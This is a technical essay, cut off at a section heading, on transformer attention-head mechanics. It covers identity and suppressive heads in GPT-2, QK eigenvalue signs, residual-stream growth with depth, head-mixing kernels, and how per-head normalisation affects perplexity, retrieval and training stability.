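*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) found that L4H7 in GPT-2 Small is an identity head. The paper's "projection kernel", another unrelated use of the word "kernel", measures how much the directions one head writes to overlap with the directions another head reads from. For heads with 64 dimensions, it ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 64 (complete overlap), and random directions in GPT-2 Small would give about 5.3.

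L4H7 stood out as a hub because its value weights overlap strongly with the outputs of many earlier heads, and its output overlaps strongly with the keys of many later ones. This suggests that it gathers information at a position and passes it on. But the residual stream already carries information forward, and Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open what the head adds to it.

An identity head doesn't necessarily copy, because the attention map doesn't determine what the head writes. An identity head with positive OV eigenvalues would strengthen what the position already contains. Elhage and colleagues observed heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative OV eigenvalues, and they suggest that these heads delete information to make room for more.

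L10H7 shows the same gap between where a head attends and what it writes. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that it scores highly as an induction head, which normally finds an earlier passage like the current one and copies the token that came next. However, McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 lowers the repeated token's score on repeated sequences of random tokens more than any other head in the model does.

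### Avoiding a word without suppressing it

In GPT-2 Small, head L1H5 attends from a word to related words, such as from "red" to "green" and "blue" or from "cat" to "dog", but not from a word to itself. If the text contains no related word, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text. This behaviour comes from the QK matrix, so L1H5 is not suppressive in the sense that L10H7 is.

The mechanism depends on the symmetric part of the QK matrix, $S = \tfrac{1}{2}(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^{\top})$. The remaining part is antisymmetric and always contributes zero when a vector is compared with itself. If $p_i$ are the eigenvectors of $S$ and $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalues, the score between a word's vector $x$ and another word's vector $y$ is

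$$x S y^{\top} = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(x\cdot p_i)(y\cdot p_i)$$

When $y$ equals $x$, every term contains a square, so each negative eigenvalue can only lower the score.

Suppose one direction represents being a colour, with an eigenvalue of 2, and another separates red from blue, with an eigenvalue of −1. Along these directions, "red" is (1, 1), "blue" is (1, −1) and "chair" is (0, 0). The score of "red" with "blue" is $2 + 1 = 3$, with itself $2 - 1 = 1$, and with "chair" 0. The positive eigenvalue raises the scores between colours, and the negative one makes "red" score higher with "blue" than with itself. In L1H5, increasing the magnitude of the negative eigenvalues further reduces words' attention to themselves, while reversing the sign of these eigenvalues makes words attend to themselves.

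Google's Gemma 3 12B, a much newer model, can lower an answer's score by reducing attention to a relevant word. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions that contain "not". Several middle-layer heads that normally support "Madrid" attend less to "Spain" in the negated question. Restoring the information these heads normally take from "Spain" made the model favour "Madrid" more. Other heads and neurons promote alternatives such as "Paris".

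The OV matrix would not show this mechanism, since the heads lower the answer's score by contributing less support. The mechanism is also unreliable. Across eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, negating the question left the answer unchanged in 37% to 71% of cases.

### Positive and negative eigenvalues in fourteen models

In *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, O'Desky (2026) examined the symmetric part of the QK matrix for all 9,512 heads in fourteen language models and found that exactly half of the non-zero eigenvalues were negative in every head. A head with 64 dimensions has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. In L1H5, 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues are negative, which had looked like a possible cause of the head's unusual behaviour, but no one had checked whether that number was unusual.

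O'Desky proved that the way heads are built limits a head with $n$ dimensions to $n$ positive eigenvalues and $n$ negative ones. The head's QK matrix has rank at most $n$, so in a residual stream with $N$ dimensions it maps a space of at least $N-n$ dimensions to zero. Every vector in that space has a score of zero with itself. The eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span a space in which every non-zero vector has a positive score with itself. The two spaces therefore share only the zero vector, so there are at most $n$ positive eigenvalues. The same argument applies to the negative ones.

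Low rank sets these upper limits, but the matrix reaches both only if the query and key weights together span $2n$ independent directions. If the query and key weights were identical, the matrix would have $n$ positive eigenvalues and no negative ones. Almost any choice of separate query and key weights meets the condition if $n$ is at most half of $N$.

We therefore can't learn anything about training from the number of positive and negative eigenvalues, but we can from their sizes. Take a head with one dimension, whose query weights project onto the direction $u$ and whose key weights project onto the direction $v$. If $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and dot product $t$, the two eigenvalues of the symmetric part are $(t+1)/2$ and $(t-1)/2$. For both $t = 0.8$ and $t = -0.8$, one eigenvalue is positive and the other is negative. But at $t = 0.8$ they are 0.9 and −0.1, so the head mostly gives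 similar vectors higher scores, while at $t = -0.8$ they are 0.1 and −0.9, so it mostly gives them lower scores.

The eigenvalue score can still be informative despite the theorem, because it is computed from the complete matrix rather than its symmetric part. In the one-dimensional example, the complete matrix has a single non-zero eigenvalue, $t$, so its score is +1 or −1.

In heads with random weights, the positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally large. O'Desky sorted the trained heads by which side had become larger, and the results vary widely between models:

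| Model | Heads | Positive side larger | About equal | Negative side larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 36.8% | 34.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 64.3% | 22.6% | 13.1% |
| OPT-350M | 384 | 78.9% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 960 | 23.2% | 55.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,280 | 36.8% | 53.8% | 9.5% |
| All fourteen models | 9,512 | 57.4% | 28.5% | 14.1% |

Mistral Small rotates queries and keys according to their distance apart, so its figures apply only at a distance of zero. Across all the models combined, 14.1% of heads have larger negative eigenvalues than positive ones, which tends to lower a vector's score with itself. This percentage does not estimate how many heads suppress the words they attend to, because suppression depends on the OV matrix.

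## Why do kernel values grow in deeper layers?

A head's influence depends on both how strongly it writes and whether it copies or subtracts. The diagonal values of a head kernel multiply each head's own map, so they seem to measure that strength directly. Golovneva and colleagues found that the average diagonal value rises from the early layers to the late ones in a model without per-head normalisation. They show the rise in a chart but give no figures in the text, so its size is less clear than its direction. The rise is absent in a model with per-head normalisation, which cancels such scaling.

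They suggest that the larger kernels are "probably to compete with the residual stream", which grows with depth. There is good evidence that the stream grows, but very little evidence that this growth causes the kernels to grow.

### How a larger stream dilutes each output

In a pre-norm model like the one studied, each layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the original. An output of length 1 is 10% of the length of a stream of length 10, but only 1% of a stream of length 100. If the output is at right angles to the stream, it turns the stream by 5.7 degrees in the first case and 0.57 degrees in the second. Later layers and the final prediction are also computed from a normalised stream. Normalisation removes the stream's length, so the output affects them through this change in direction.

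Adding an output $u$ to a stream $x$ changes the squared length as follows:

$$\|x+u\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|u\|^2 + 2\,x\cdot u$$

The stream gets longer unless the output points against it strongly enough for the last term to outweigh the second. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) argues that this is unlikely layer after layer in a high-dimensional space. Early in training, outputs tend to point the same way as the stream, so its length can grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

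*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that after $L$ independent outputs of length 1, the stream has a typical length of $\sqrt{L}$, so the next output needs about that length to be able to overwrite its contents. Each of the 24 layers in Golovneva and colleagues' main model adds two outputs, one from attention and one from the feedforward layer. If these outputs were independent and all had length 1, and ignoring the initial token vector, the attention output would be 71% as long as the stream in layer 2 but only 15% as long in layer 24.

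Larger outputs in late layers would restore the balance, but they would also make the stream grow faster. If every output were 30% of the stream's length and at right angles to it, each one would lengthen the stream by 4.4%. After 48 outputs the stream would be about eight times as long, and the last outputs would have to be about eight times as large as the first.

### How fast the stream grows in trained models

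In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network, and is almost five times as great at layer 41 as at layer 5. The OV matrices, with the normalisation's learned factors included, grow at a similar rate, so a plain model can increase its heads' output without a kernel. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, however, the stream shrinks over part of the network.

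Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, measured the variance of each layer's output in a pre-norm model with 130 million parameters and found that it accumulates with depth. They describe the growth as exponential, but their proof only places it between linear and exponential, and it assumes that the vectors and weights are independent and normally distributed. The formula they derive multiplies the variance $\sigma_\ell^2$ at layer $\ell$ by $1 + 1/\sigma_\ell$:

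$$\sigma_{\ell+1}^2 \approx \sigma_\ell^2 + \sigma_\ell$$

Once $\sigma_\ell$ is large, this increases $\sigma_\ell$ by about one half per layer, so the stream's length would grow linearly with depth, not exponentially.

Later experiments also found growth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares models that differ only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers, and finds that the deeper ones have higher variance at the last layer. Figliolia and Millidge found residual streams up to 120 times as long as those in models they had designed to prevent the growth.

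The outputs of late layers generally don't grow in proportion to the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's output relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays low until the last few layers. Sun and colleagues removed single layers from several pre-norm models and found that many of the later ones made little difference to scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also trained two small models that differed only in where they normalised. Most layers after the first were dispensable in the pre-norm model, but the deeper layers mattered more in the model that normalised after each addition. They call the weakness of late layers the "curse of depth", and *DepthBench* (2026) also lists the name "Pre-LN dilution".

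A small contribution may be enough if late layers only need to refine a nearly finished prediction. Figliolia and Millidge acknowledge this possibility but argue that the architecture is also responsible. A layer usually needs larger weights to produce a larger output, but weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Normalisation also removes the stream's length from the layer's input, so the layer's output cannot depend on it. If the stream has length 50 at one token and 200 at another, an output of length 10 is 20% of the first and 5% of the second.

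A head kernel avoids most of the first obstacle. Golovneva and colleagues trained their main model with a weight decay of 0.05, and one head in it has 147,456 output weights. If a typical output weight is 0.02, doubling all of them raises the sum of their squares, which is roughly what weight decay penalises, by 177. Doubling a kernel row of (1, −0.5) has the same effect on the head's output but raises the sum by only 3.75. This difference exists in every layer, so it can explain large kernel values but not, by itself, why they rise with depth. The kernel doesn't help with the second obstacle, because it multiplies the maps by the same numbers at every token.

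### Why the kernel alone does not show the size of the output

In a model without per-head normalisation, the same head can have a large kernel and small output weights, or the reverse. If $c$ is any number other than zero, then for head 1

$$\big(c\,w_{11}A^1 + c\,w_{12}A^2\big)\,H W_V^1\,\frac{W_O^1}{c} \;=\; \big(w_{11}A^1 + w_{12}A^2\big)\,H W_V^1 W_O^1$$

where $H$ again contains all the input vectors. Multiplying the kernel row by $c$ and dividing the head's output weights by $c$ leaves every prediction unchanged. The value weights could absorb the change instead.

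A larger diagonal value is therefore compatible with a stronger head, an equally strong one or a weaker one. The table compares an early head with three possible late heads. The third column gives the length of what the head would write with a diagonal value of 1 and no mixing:

| Head | Diagonal value | Length before the kernel | Length of output | Length of stream | Share of stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
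| Early | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Late, keeping up | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Late, partly keeping up | 2 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| Late, no stronger than the early head | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

All three late heads have the same kernel value. Golovneva and colleagues report how the kernels grow but not how large the matching output weights are, so their chart does not show which of these cases applies.

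The rescaling preserves the ratio of the two entries in a row. The row (1, −0.5) can become (2, −1), or (−1, 0.5) if the output weights change sign, but it can't become (1, 0.5). So the contrastive pattern, unlike kernel magnitude, is a property of the head's computation.

Contrast, in which a head subtracts other tokens' value vectors, could produce some of the growth. A kernel row of (1, −0.5) halves the part that all tokens' value vectors share, and a head could restore that part by doubling the row to (2, −1). If late layers subtracted more than early ones, their diagonal kernel values might rise even if the residual stream vectors stayed the same length.

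For kernels that mix logits before the softmax, multiplying a kernel column by $c$ has no effect if the corresponding head's QK matrix is divided by $c$. The magnitude of these kernels is tied to how sharply heads attend, and is an even weaker indicator of how much they write.

### What to measure instead

The relevant quantity is the length of a head's output, after the kernel and output weights, divided by the length of the stream at the same position. Researchers would need to average this ratio over ordinary text, since it depends on the attention maps and the values. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* makes this comparison for whole attention and feedforward layers, and the same calculation works for single heads.

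Direction matters too. An output that points exactly along the stream lengthens it without turning it, and normalisation then removes the change. The part that turns the stream is

$$u_\perp = u - \frac{u\cdot x}{\|x\|^2}\,x$$

An output of length 10 at a 60-degree angle to a stream of length 100 has a perpendicular part of length 8.7. At 10 degrees, that part would have length 1.7.

A quicker check, which needs only the weights, is to multiply the kernel row by the head's OV matrix, including the learned factors from the input normalisation. Rescaling cannot change this product, but the product is only a rough guide to real outputs. In GPT-2 XL, feeding random vectors through the OV matrices gives outputs about five times as large as those the attention layers produce on real text.

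Even a matching rise in output size would not prove that the growing residual stream caused it. A stronger test would be to train head kernels in a model whose residual stream cannot dilute the outputs of later layers. If Golovneva and colleagues are right, the kernels should then stay about the same size at every depth.

Figliolia and Millidge have built a suitable model, though without head kernels. It stores the stream's length separately from its direction, removes the part of each output that points along the stream, and rescales the rest to a controlled size. These changes made the layers' contributions more equal and lowered the training loss, with the largest gains in the deepest models. They had earlier tried simply multiplying each output by the stream's current length, but outputs that pointed along the stream made it grow exponentially, and training became very unstable.

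### Scaling that shrinks with depth

Some designs multiply the heads' outputs by a fixed number that gets smaller with depth, the opposite of the growth in the kernels. In *Differential Transformer*, the multiplier follows per-head normalisation and equals $1-\lambda_{\text{init}}$, where $\lambda_{\text{init}}$ is the starting value of the subtraction coefficient. In layer $l$ it is

$$1-\lambda_{\text{init}} = 0.2 + 0.6\,e^{-0.3(l-1)}$$

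Microsoft's code for the method, *multihead_diffattn.py*, applies the same sequence: it normalises each head's output with RMSNorm, multiplies by $1-\lambda_{\text{init}}$, and then applies the output weights. Sun and colleagues' method, LayerNorm Scaling, instead multiplies each layer's normalised input by $1/\sqrt{l}$. The two schedules are surprisingly close:

| Layer | $1-\lambda_{\text{init}}$ | $1/\sqrt{l}$ |
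|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The differential multiplier is meant to keep gradients similar to those in a plain Transformer. At the start of training, subtraction shrinks a head's output to roughly $1-\lambda_{\text{init}}$ times its usual size. Normalisation alone would restore the usual size and magnify the gradients by the same factor, and the multiplier undoes this. The multiplier falls with depth only because the designers made $\lambda_{\text{init}}$ rise with depth.

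The multiplier also doesn't limit how much a trained head can write, because the output weights come after it and can grow to cancel it. In layer 24, they would need to become five times as large. The kernel can therefore rise with depth while the multiplier falls, because the multiplier only sets the starting point from which training produces the kernel.

Golovneva and colleagues compared differential attention's layer-dependent scaling with several alternatives, including the learned gate that their revised model uses instead. Perplexities for two arrangements of the head kernels are:

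| Scaling used with per-head normalisation | Head kernels after softmax | Head kernels before and after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.13 | 11.03 |
| Exponential, as in differential attention | 11.09 | 10.99 |
| Square-root | 11.41 | Not reported |
| Learned gate | Not reported | 10.95 |

Exponential scaling lowers perplexity by 0.04 in both arrangements, or loss by about 0.004. Giving every layer of a differential model the same $\lambda_{\text{init}}$, which also makes the multiplier constant, changes the loss by a similarly small amount. The shape of the schedule seems to have a small effect, and a learned gate does slightly better.

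Square-root scaling is much worse, and even the plain Transformer's 11.25 is better. Golovneva and colleagues call this surprising. The size of the multipliers is unlikely to be the reason, because the exponential multiplier is never more than about a quarter smaller than the square-root one. Where the scaling is applied may matter more. If Golovneva and colleagues applied square-root scaling to the layer's input, as Sun and colleagues do, it would shrink both queries and keys, so the logits in layer 24 would be 24 times smaller unless the weights grew to compensate. A logit of 6 would become 0.25, and the attention map would be almost flat.

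Sun and colleagues nevertheless found that LayerNorm Scaling improved models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. They argue that it slows the growth of the stream and so lets deep layers contribute more. The method worked less well with scaled initialisation, a common technique that starts some weights at smaller values in deeper models.

Other researchers have not confirmed that LayerNorm Scaling benefits late layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports no discernible improvement in how models use their depth, and finds that the method concentrates computation in earlier layers. The simple model of independent outputs suggests why. If every layer's output has length 1, layer 24's output is 21% as long as the stream it is added to. Scaling each output by $1/\sqrt{l}$ slows the stream's growth, but it shrinks late outputs more than it shrinks the stream,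 so layer 24's figure falls to 11%. In tests with up to 512 layers, *LayerRoPE* found that models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even at the best learning rate for each depth.

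## What does normalising each head's output do to its kernel?

Golovneva and colleagues' kernels grow with depth only in the model that doesn't normalise each head's output. Normalising the output makes the kernel's size irrelevant to the predictions, so the size no longer indicates the head's strength. Normalisation also changes what the model computes and learns, which affects perplexity, retrieval and training stability.

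### Losing the size but keeping the ratio

The model mixes the two maps, applies the result to head 1's values $V^1$, and then normalises the output. Multiplying both numbers in the kernel row by a positive number $c$ turns the output vector $o$ into $c\,o$. Its root mean square also becomes $c$ times as large, so the factor cancels:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(c\,o)=\frac{c\,o}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (c\,o_j)^2}}\odot\gamma=\frac{o}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j o_j^2}}\odot\gamma=\text{RMSNorm}(o)$$

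This ignores the small constant $\epsilon$, which matters only when the output is almost zero.

Take the earlier maps, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for head 1 and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for head 2, and let the three tokens have the values (8, 2), (10, 4) and (−10, 4). With $\gamma = 1$, four kernel rows give:

| Kernel row | Output | Root mean square | Normalised output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | (7, 1) | 5 | (1.4, 0.2) |
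| (2, −1) | (14, 2) | 10 | (1.4, 0.2) |
| (1, 0) | (6.8, 2.8) | 5.2 | (1.31, 0.54) |
| (2, 0) | (13.6, 5.6) | 10.4 | (1.31, 0.54) |

The rows (1, −0.5) and (2, −1) have the same effect after normalisation, and both still differ from (1, 0). Contrast can therefore still be read from the kernel, because it depends on the ratio of the two numbers. The identity-with-scaling pattern loses its meaning, since every row $(c, 0)$ with positive $c$ now has the same effect as having no kernel.

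A negative $c$ flips the sign of the output, which the output weights can undo. Only the direction of each row's two numbers matters, so a single angle can replace them. The 768 head-kernel numbers in Golovneva and colleagues' main model therefore reduce to 384 angles that affect its predictions.

In a model without normalisation, by contrast, rescaling a row requires matching changes to the value or output weights.

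The argument applies only to kernels that act after the softmax. Doubling a row that mixes logits makes the attention map sharper, which changes the output's direction as well as its length. Normalisation doesn't undo the change in direction, so the size of key-query kernels and pre-softmax head kernels still matters.

### Why training ignores the size

If the loss $L$ is the same for every positive multiple of a row, its derivative with respect to the multiple $c$ is zero. At $c = 1$ this gives

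$$0=\frac{\partial L(c\,w)}{\partial c}=w_{11}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{11}}+w_{12}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{12}}$$

so the gradient is at right angles to the row. *AdamP* (2020) uses this one-line proof for any weights whose scale doesn't affect the output, and *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) notes that such weights can be a small part of a network, such as one row of a matrix. For the row (1, −0.5), the gradient must point along (0.5, 1) or directly away from it. Training can turn the row, but the gradient never pulls it towards a larger or smaller size.

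The size still changes as a side effect. A step of (0.05, 0.1) turns (1, −0.5) into (1.05, −0.4), which changes the ratio from −0.5 to −0.38 and lengthens the row from 1.118 to 1.124. Plain gradient descent can only make the row longer, and a longer row turns more slowly. According to *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (2022), doubling such weights halves their gradient. The step is then half as large and the row twice as long, so the angle changes only a quarter as much.

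Weight decay shrinks the row, and *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes an equilibrium size at which this shrinkage balances the growth from training steps. The balance is more complicated with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient for each number separately, so their steps aren't exactly at right angles to the row. With either kind of optimiser, the size of a normalised kernel is mostly a by-product of the training settings.

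The model can still control how strongly a head writes, but only after the normalisation. In Golovneva and colleagues' normalised model, each head's output has a length of $\sqrt{96}$, or about 9.8, at every token before the learned gain $\gamma$ is applied. The normalisation has only 96 parameters per layer, so all the heads in a layer share one gain vector. This gain can strengthen all the heads together, but making one head stronger than another requires changing its output weights.

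Rescaling the output weights can also have the same effect as changing the gain. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that the weights of a following attention layer can absorb an RMSNorm gain, and the same algebra applies to the output weights here. *NormFormer* (2021), an earlier design, multiplies each head's output by its own learned number. The output weights can cancel this number, just as they can cancel the size of an unnormalised kernel, so it isn't a direct measure of the head's strength.

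### The kernels with and without normalisation

Golovneva and colleagues explain that the diagonal values don't grow with depth in the normalised model because normalisation "will undo the effect of such scaling". More precisely, increasing a diagonal value in a late layer without changing the ratio would not lower the loss, so no gradient drives such an increase.

Late heads in the normalised model could still write more strongly than early ones, since their gain and output weights may have grown instead of their kernels. The missing kernel growth is only weak evidence that kernels grow to compete with the residual stream, because normalisation should remove the growth if it serves to enlarge the heads' outputs for any reason.

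Golovneva and colleagues also chart the average ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal values for both models. This makes for a fairer comparison, because rescaling a row doesn't change the ratio. Different ratios would suggest that normalisation changes how the heads mix, while similar ratios would suggest that it mainly removes the growth in size. Golovneva and colleagues draw no conclusion from this comparison. Their revised paper cites the ratio chart as evidence that the kernels grow, but this is probably a mistake, because a ratio doesn't measure size.

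Averaging ratios can also let one head with a small diagonal value dominate its layer's average, in addition to cancelling opposite signs. For example, a row of (0.05, 0.5) has a ratio of 10. The angle of each row would be a safer measure. It is 0° for (1, 0), about −27° for both (1, −0.5) and (2, −1), and 84° for (0.05, 0.5).

### Why ordinary weights can no longer absorb the kernel

Without normalisation, a pair of mixed heads is equivalent to two unmixed heads with altered OV matrices. Normalisation breaks this equivalence. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the root mean squares of the two heads' outputs at the current token, and let the OV matrices include the gain. The pair then writes

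$$A^1H\left(\frac{w_{11}}{r_1}W_{OV}^1+\frac{w_{21}}{r_2}W_{OV}^2\right)+A^2H\left(\frac{w_{12}}{r_1}W_{OV}^1+\frac{w_{22}}{r_2}W_{OV}^2\right)$$

with $A^1$ and $A^2$ standing for the current token's rows. Since $r_1$ and $r_2$ differ from token to token, no fixed OV matrices can reproduce the result in general. The kernel's entries also no longer give the strength at which each map contributes, which is now $w_{11}/r_1$ rather than $w_{11}$. Within a row, both entries have the same divisor, so their ratio is still correct at every token.

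*Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* uses a related argument to explain why its mixing of keys and values does nothing without normalisation. If the mixing table and the head weights are just multiplied together, a small training step changes their product in much the same way as it would ordinary weights, so the model tends to behave like a plain Transformer. The paper argues that a non-linear step such as normalisation prevents this.

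This cannot be a general rule. Ding and colleagues' mixing table improved accuracy even though it was mathematically redundant. Golovneva and colleagues' kernels lowered perplexity from 11.25 to 11.16 without per-head normalisation.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also attribute the benefit of normalising heads to non-linearity. A non-linear step between the value and output weights, which otherwise act as a single OV matrix, makes the head more expressive. Normalising each head lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.847 in their 15-billion-parameter model, which has about 2.5 billion parameters active per token.

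Their other tests suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Applying SiLU, a common non-linear function, at the same point reduced perplexity only to 5.975. Adding a linear function of the current token's vector to the head outputs reduced it to 5.882, although that variant has extra parameters.

### Better predictions, worse retrieval

Golovneva and colleagues trained several arrangements of their kernels both ways, as well as differential attention. Normalisation lowered perplexity in every case:

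| Model | With normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Key-query kernels before softmax, head kernels after | 11.09 | 11.16 |
| Both kinds before softmax | 11.10 | 11.20 |
| Both kinds after softmax | 11.11 | 11.19 |
| Differential attention | 11.14 | 11.19 |

The benefit is largest when both kinds of kernel come before the softmax. Normalisation does not erase the kernels' size there, so the benefit can't depend on erasing it. The depth-dependent multiplier used with normalisation accounts for 0.04 of the main model's 0.07 improvement, leaving about 0.03 for normalisation itself.

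Normalisation also improves perplexity on LAMBADA from 15.2 to 13.6 and the average benchmark score from 43.9 to 44.4.

The results reverse when the model has to retrieve hidden facts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first after the original training on texts of 2,000 tokens and then after further training on texts of 4,000:

| Hidden facts | 2,000 tokens, normalised | 2,000 tokens, not normalised | 4,000 tokens, normalised | 4,000 tokens, not normalised |
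|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 92.8 | 95.3 | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| Four | 65.1 | 92.6 | 77.7 | 96.3 |
| Six | 63.0 | 77.4 | 67.0 | 79.0 |

The normalised model is ahead only with two facts after the longer training. With four facts, the other model leads by 27.5 points before that training and 18.6 after it.

Golovneva and colleagues do not explain the reversal. They used 500 samples for each setting, which gives a standard error of about two points at 65% accuracy, so sampling error cannot account for the larger gaps. Variation between training runs might, but they don't report it for retrieval. Normalisation helped on LAMBADA, which also tests the use of distant context, so the model without normalisation is not better at long-range tasks in general.

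One possible cause is that normalisation makes a head write at full strength even when it finds nothing relevant. When the text contains several similar facts, the output of such heads could interfere with the correct answer. No one has tested this in models with kernels, but the same property is central to the argument against normalising heads in differential attention.

### Heads that cannot stay quiet

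Ye and colleagues calculate how the size of a head's output depends on its attention map. If the value vectors are uncorrelated and each has a root mean square of 1, the output's root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}^2}$$

A head that attends to a single token has an output of size 1. One that attends evenly to $n$ tokens has weights of $1/n$ and an output of size $1/\sqrt{n}$, because the unrelated values largely cancel. For 8,192 tokens the size is about 0.011, and normalisation multiplies it by about 90 to bring it to 1.

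When no token is relevant, an ordinary head can contribute almost nothing by spreading its attention evenly, but a normalised head can't. Normalisation also prevents a head from shrinking its output by subtracting one attention map from another. Suppose two maps are identical and a head subtracts 0.95 times the second from the first. The subtraction shrinks the output to a twentieth of its size, but normalisation restores it to full size, so the subtraction has no effect. A contrastive kernel can still change which tokens a normalised head favours.

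The factor of 90 is close to a worst case, since value vectors usually share a common component. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.5, an even average over 8,192 tokens has a root mean square of about 0.71, and normalisation magnifies it only 1.4 times. Subtraction makes large factors more likely because it reduces the component that all the values share. A normalised head can also keep its contribution small by producing an output in a direction that its output weights map close to zero.

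Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, make the same observation but recommend the opposite. They found that the outputs of heads focused on a few tokens vary much more than those of heads with widely spread attention. In their view, the focused heads then dominate the residual stream merely because their outputs are larger, so normalising every head's output lets the other heads contribute equally.

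Normalisation also evens out the size of a head's output across positions in a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so averaging doesn't shrink its value as it can shrink the outputs at later positions. Li and colleagues traced how this difference leads to attention sinks, and found that normalising each head's output largely prevented them in small models.

Qiu and colleagues' experiments with gates provide evidence on these views. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates for each token. With one gate per head, the average value was only 0.172, so the gates greatly reduced most head outputs, and perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.792. Using a separate gate for every number in the output lowered perplexity to 5.761, but restricting those gates to values between 0.5 and 1 raised it to 5.900.

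Being able to turn heads down is therefore useful, but other things matter too. Normalised heads reached 5.847 without this ability, which was better than heads with the restricted gates.

### Does normalisation make training more stable?

*Differential Transformer* and its 2026 redesign reach almost opposite conclusions about per-head normalisation. In the original tests, removing it raised the loss from 3.062 to 3.122, worse than the plain Transformer's 3.087. *Differential Transformer* attributes this to unstable training and argues that the heads' statistics differ so much that the model has to bring the heads to a similar scale.

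Ye and colleagues dropped normalisation because of instability, which they attribute to very large gradients. The derivative of the normalisation is inversely proportional to the size of the head's output, so an output of size 0.011, which normalisation magnifies about 90 times, also has its gradient magnified about 90 times. The original design's multiplier, $1-\lambda_{\text{init}}$, offsets only a small part of this. It is never below 0.2, so the gradient is still magnified at least 18 times or so.

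At large learning rates, gradients in the original design fluctuated more than a plain Transformer's, and late in training they also grew more. The redesign's gradients are about as large as a plain Transformer's. Ye and colleagues say the original needed normalisation mainly because its values were twice as wide and all tokens shared one $\lambda$. The redesign changes both, and none of their published comparisons include a version of it with normalisation, so the separate effect of normalisation on stability remains uncertain.

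Head kernels fall between the two designs because they use values of ordinary width but apply the same coefficients to every token. When Golovneva and colleagues trained them without normalisation, perplexity was only slightly higher. In their experiments, removing normalisation from differential attention raised perplexity only from 11.14 to 11.19, and the model still did better than a plain Transformer. The rise corresponds to an increase in loss of about 0.004, much less than the 0.060 reported in the original paper, *Differential Transformer*.

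*Explicit Multi-head Attention* appeared in the same month as the redesign and recommends adding normalisation after mixing. It tests four learning rates on one-billion-parameter models, each trained on 50 billion tokens. Its own design, which mixes keys and values and then normalises each head, stayed stable at the highest rate, 0.003. The other designs became unstable above 0.001, the highest rate Ye and colleagues used.

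Normalisation alone cannot explain this robustness, because the original differential attention also normalises its heads and was less stable, as was a plain Transformer with normalised heads. The advantage must depend on combining normalisation with this kind of mixing. Greater stability brought only a small gain in accuracy. In the full training runs, the combined design averaged 46.39 on six benchmarks, compared with 46.36 for differential attention and 45.88 for the plain Transformer.

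Studies of plain Transformers also disagree about the value of normalising heads:

| Study | Measure | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Differential Transformer* | Loss | 3.088 | 3.086 |
| Li and colleagues | Loss | 2.781 | 2.742 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Perplexity | 6.026 | 5.847 |
| *Explicit Multi-head Attention* | Average benchmark score | 45.88 | 45.67 |

Li and colleagues averaged their result over four training runs, and the improvement is several times the variation between runs. But their models had only 152 million parameters, and they say larger ones need to be tested next. Qiu and colleagues found an improvement equivalent to about 0.03 in loss in a much larger model trained with a maximum learning rate of 0.002, so normalising heads does not always make training unstable at high learning rates. The problem that Ye and colleagues saw may depend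 on subtraction, which can leave much smaller outputs for normalisation to magnify.

These differences affect how much of the improvement can be attributed to the kernels. Golovneva and colleagues' main comparison is between a model with both kernels and normalised heads and a plain Transformer with neither. Normalisation alone probably contributes little to the gap, since adding it together with key-query kernels barely lowered perplexity. Still, comparing models without normalisation (perplexity 11.16 with kernels, 11.25 without) isolates the kernels' effect more cleanly.

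## How does layer normalisation affect the reading of heads in ordinary models?

Few language models normalise each head's output, but most normalise the residual stream before every attention and feedforward layer, and again before the final prediction. The QK and OV matrices therefore act on normalised vectors, and the token scores come from a normalised sum of everything the layers have added to the stream. Researchers who read heads from their weights can absorb most of this operation into the weights, but not the division by the vector's size, which depends on the text.

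### What folds into the weights

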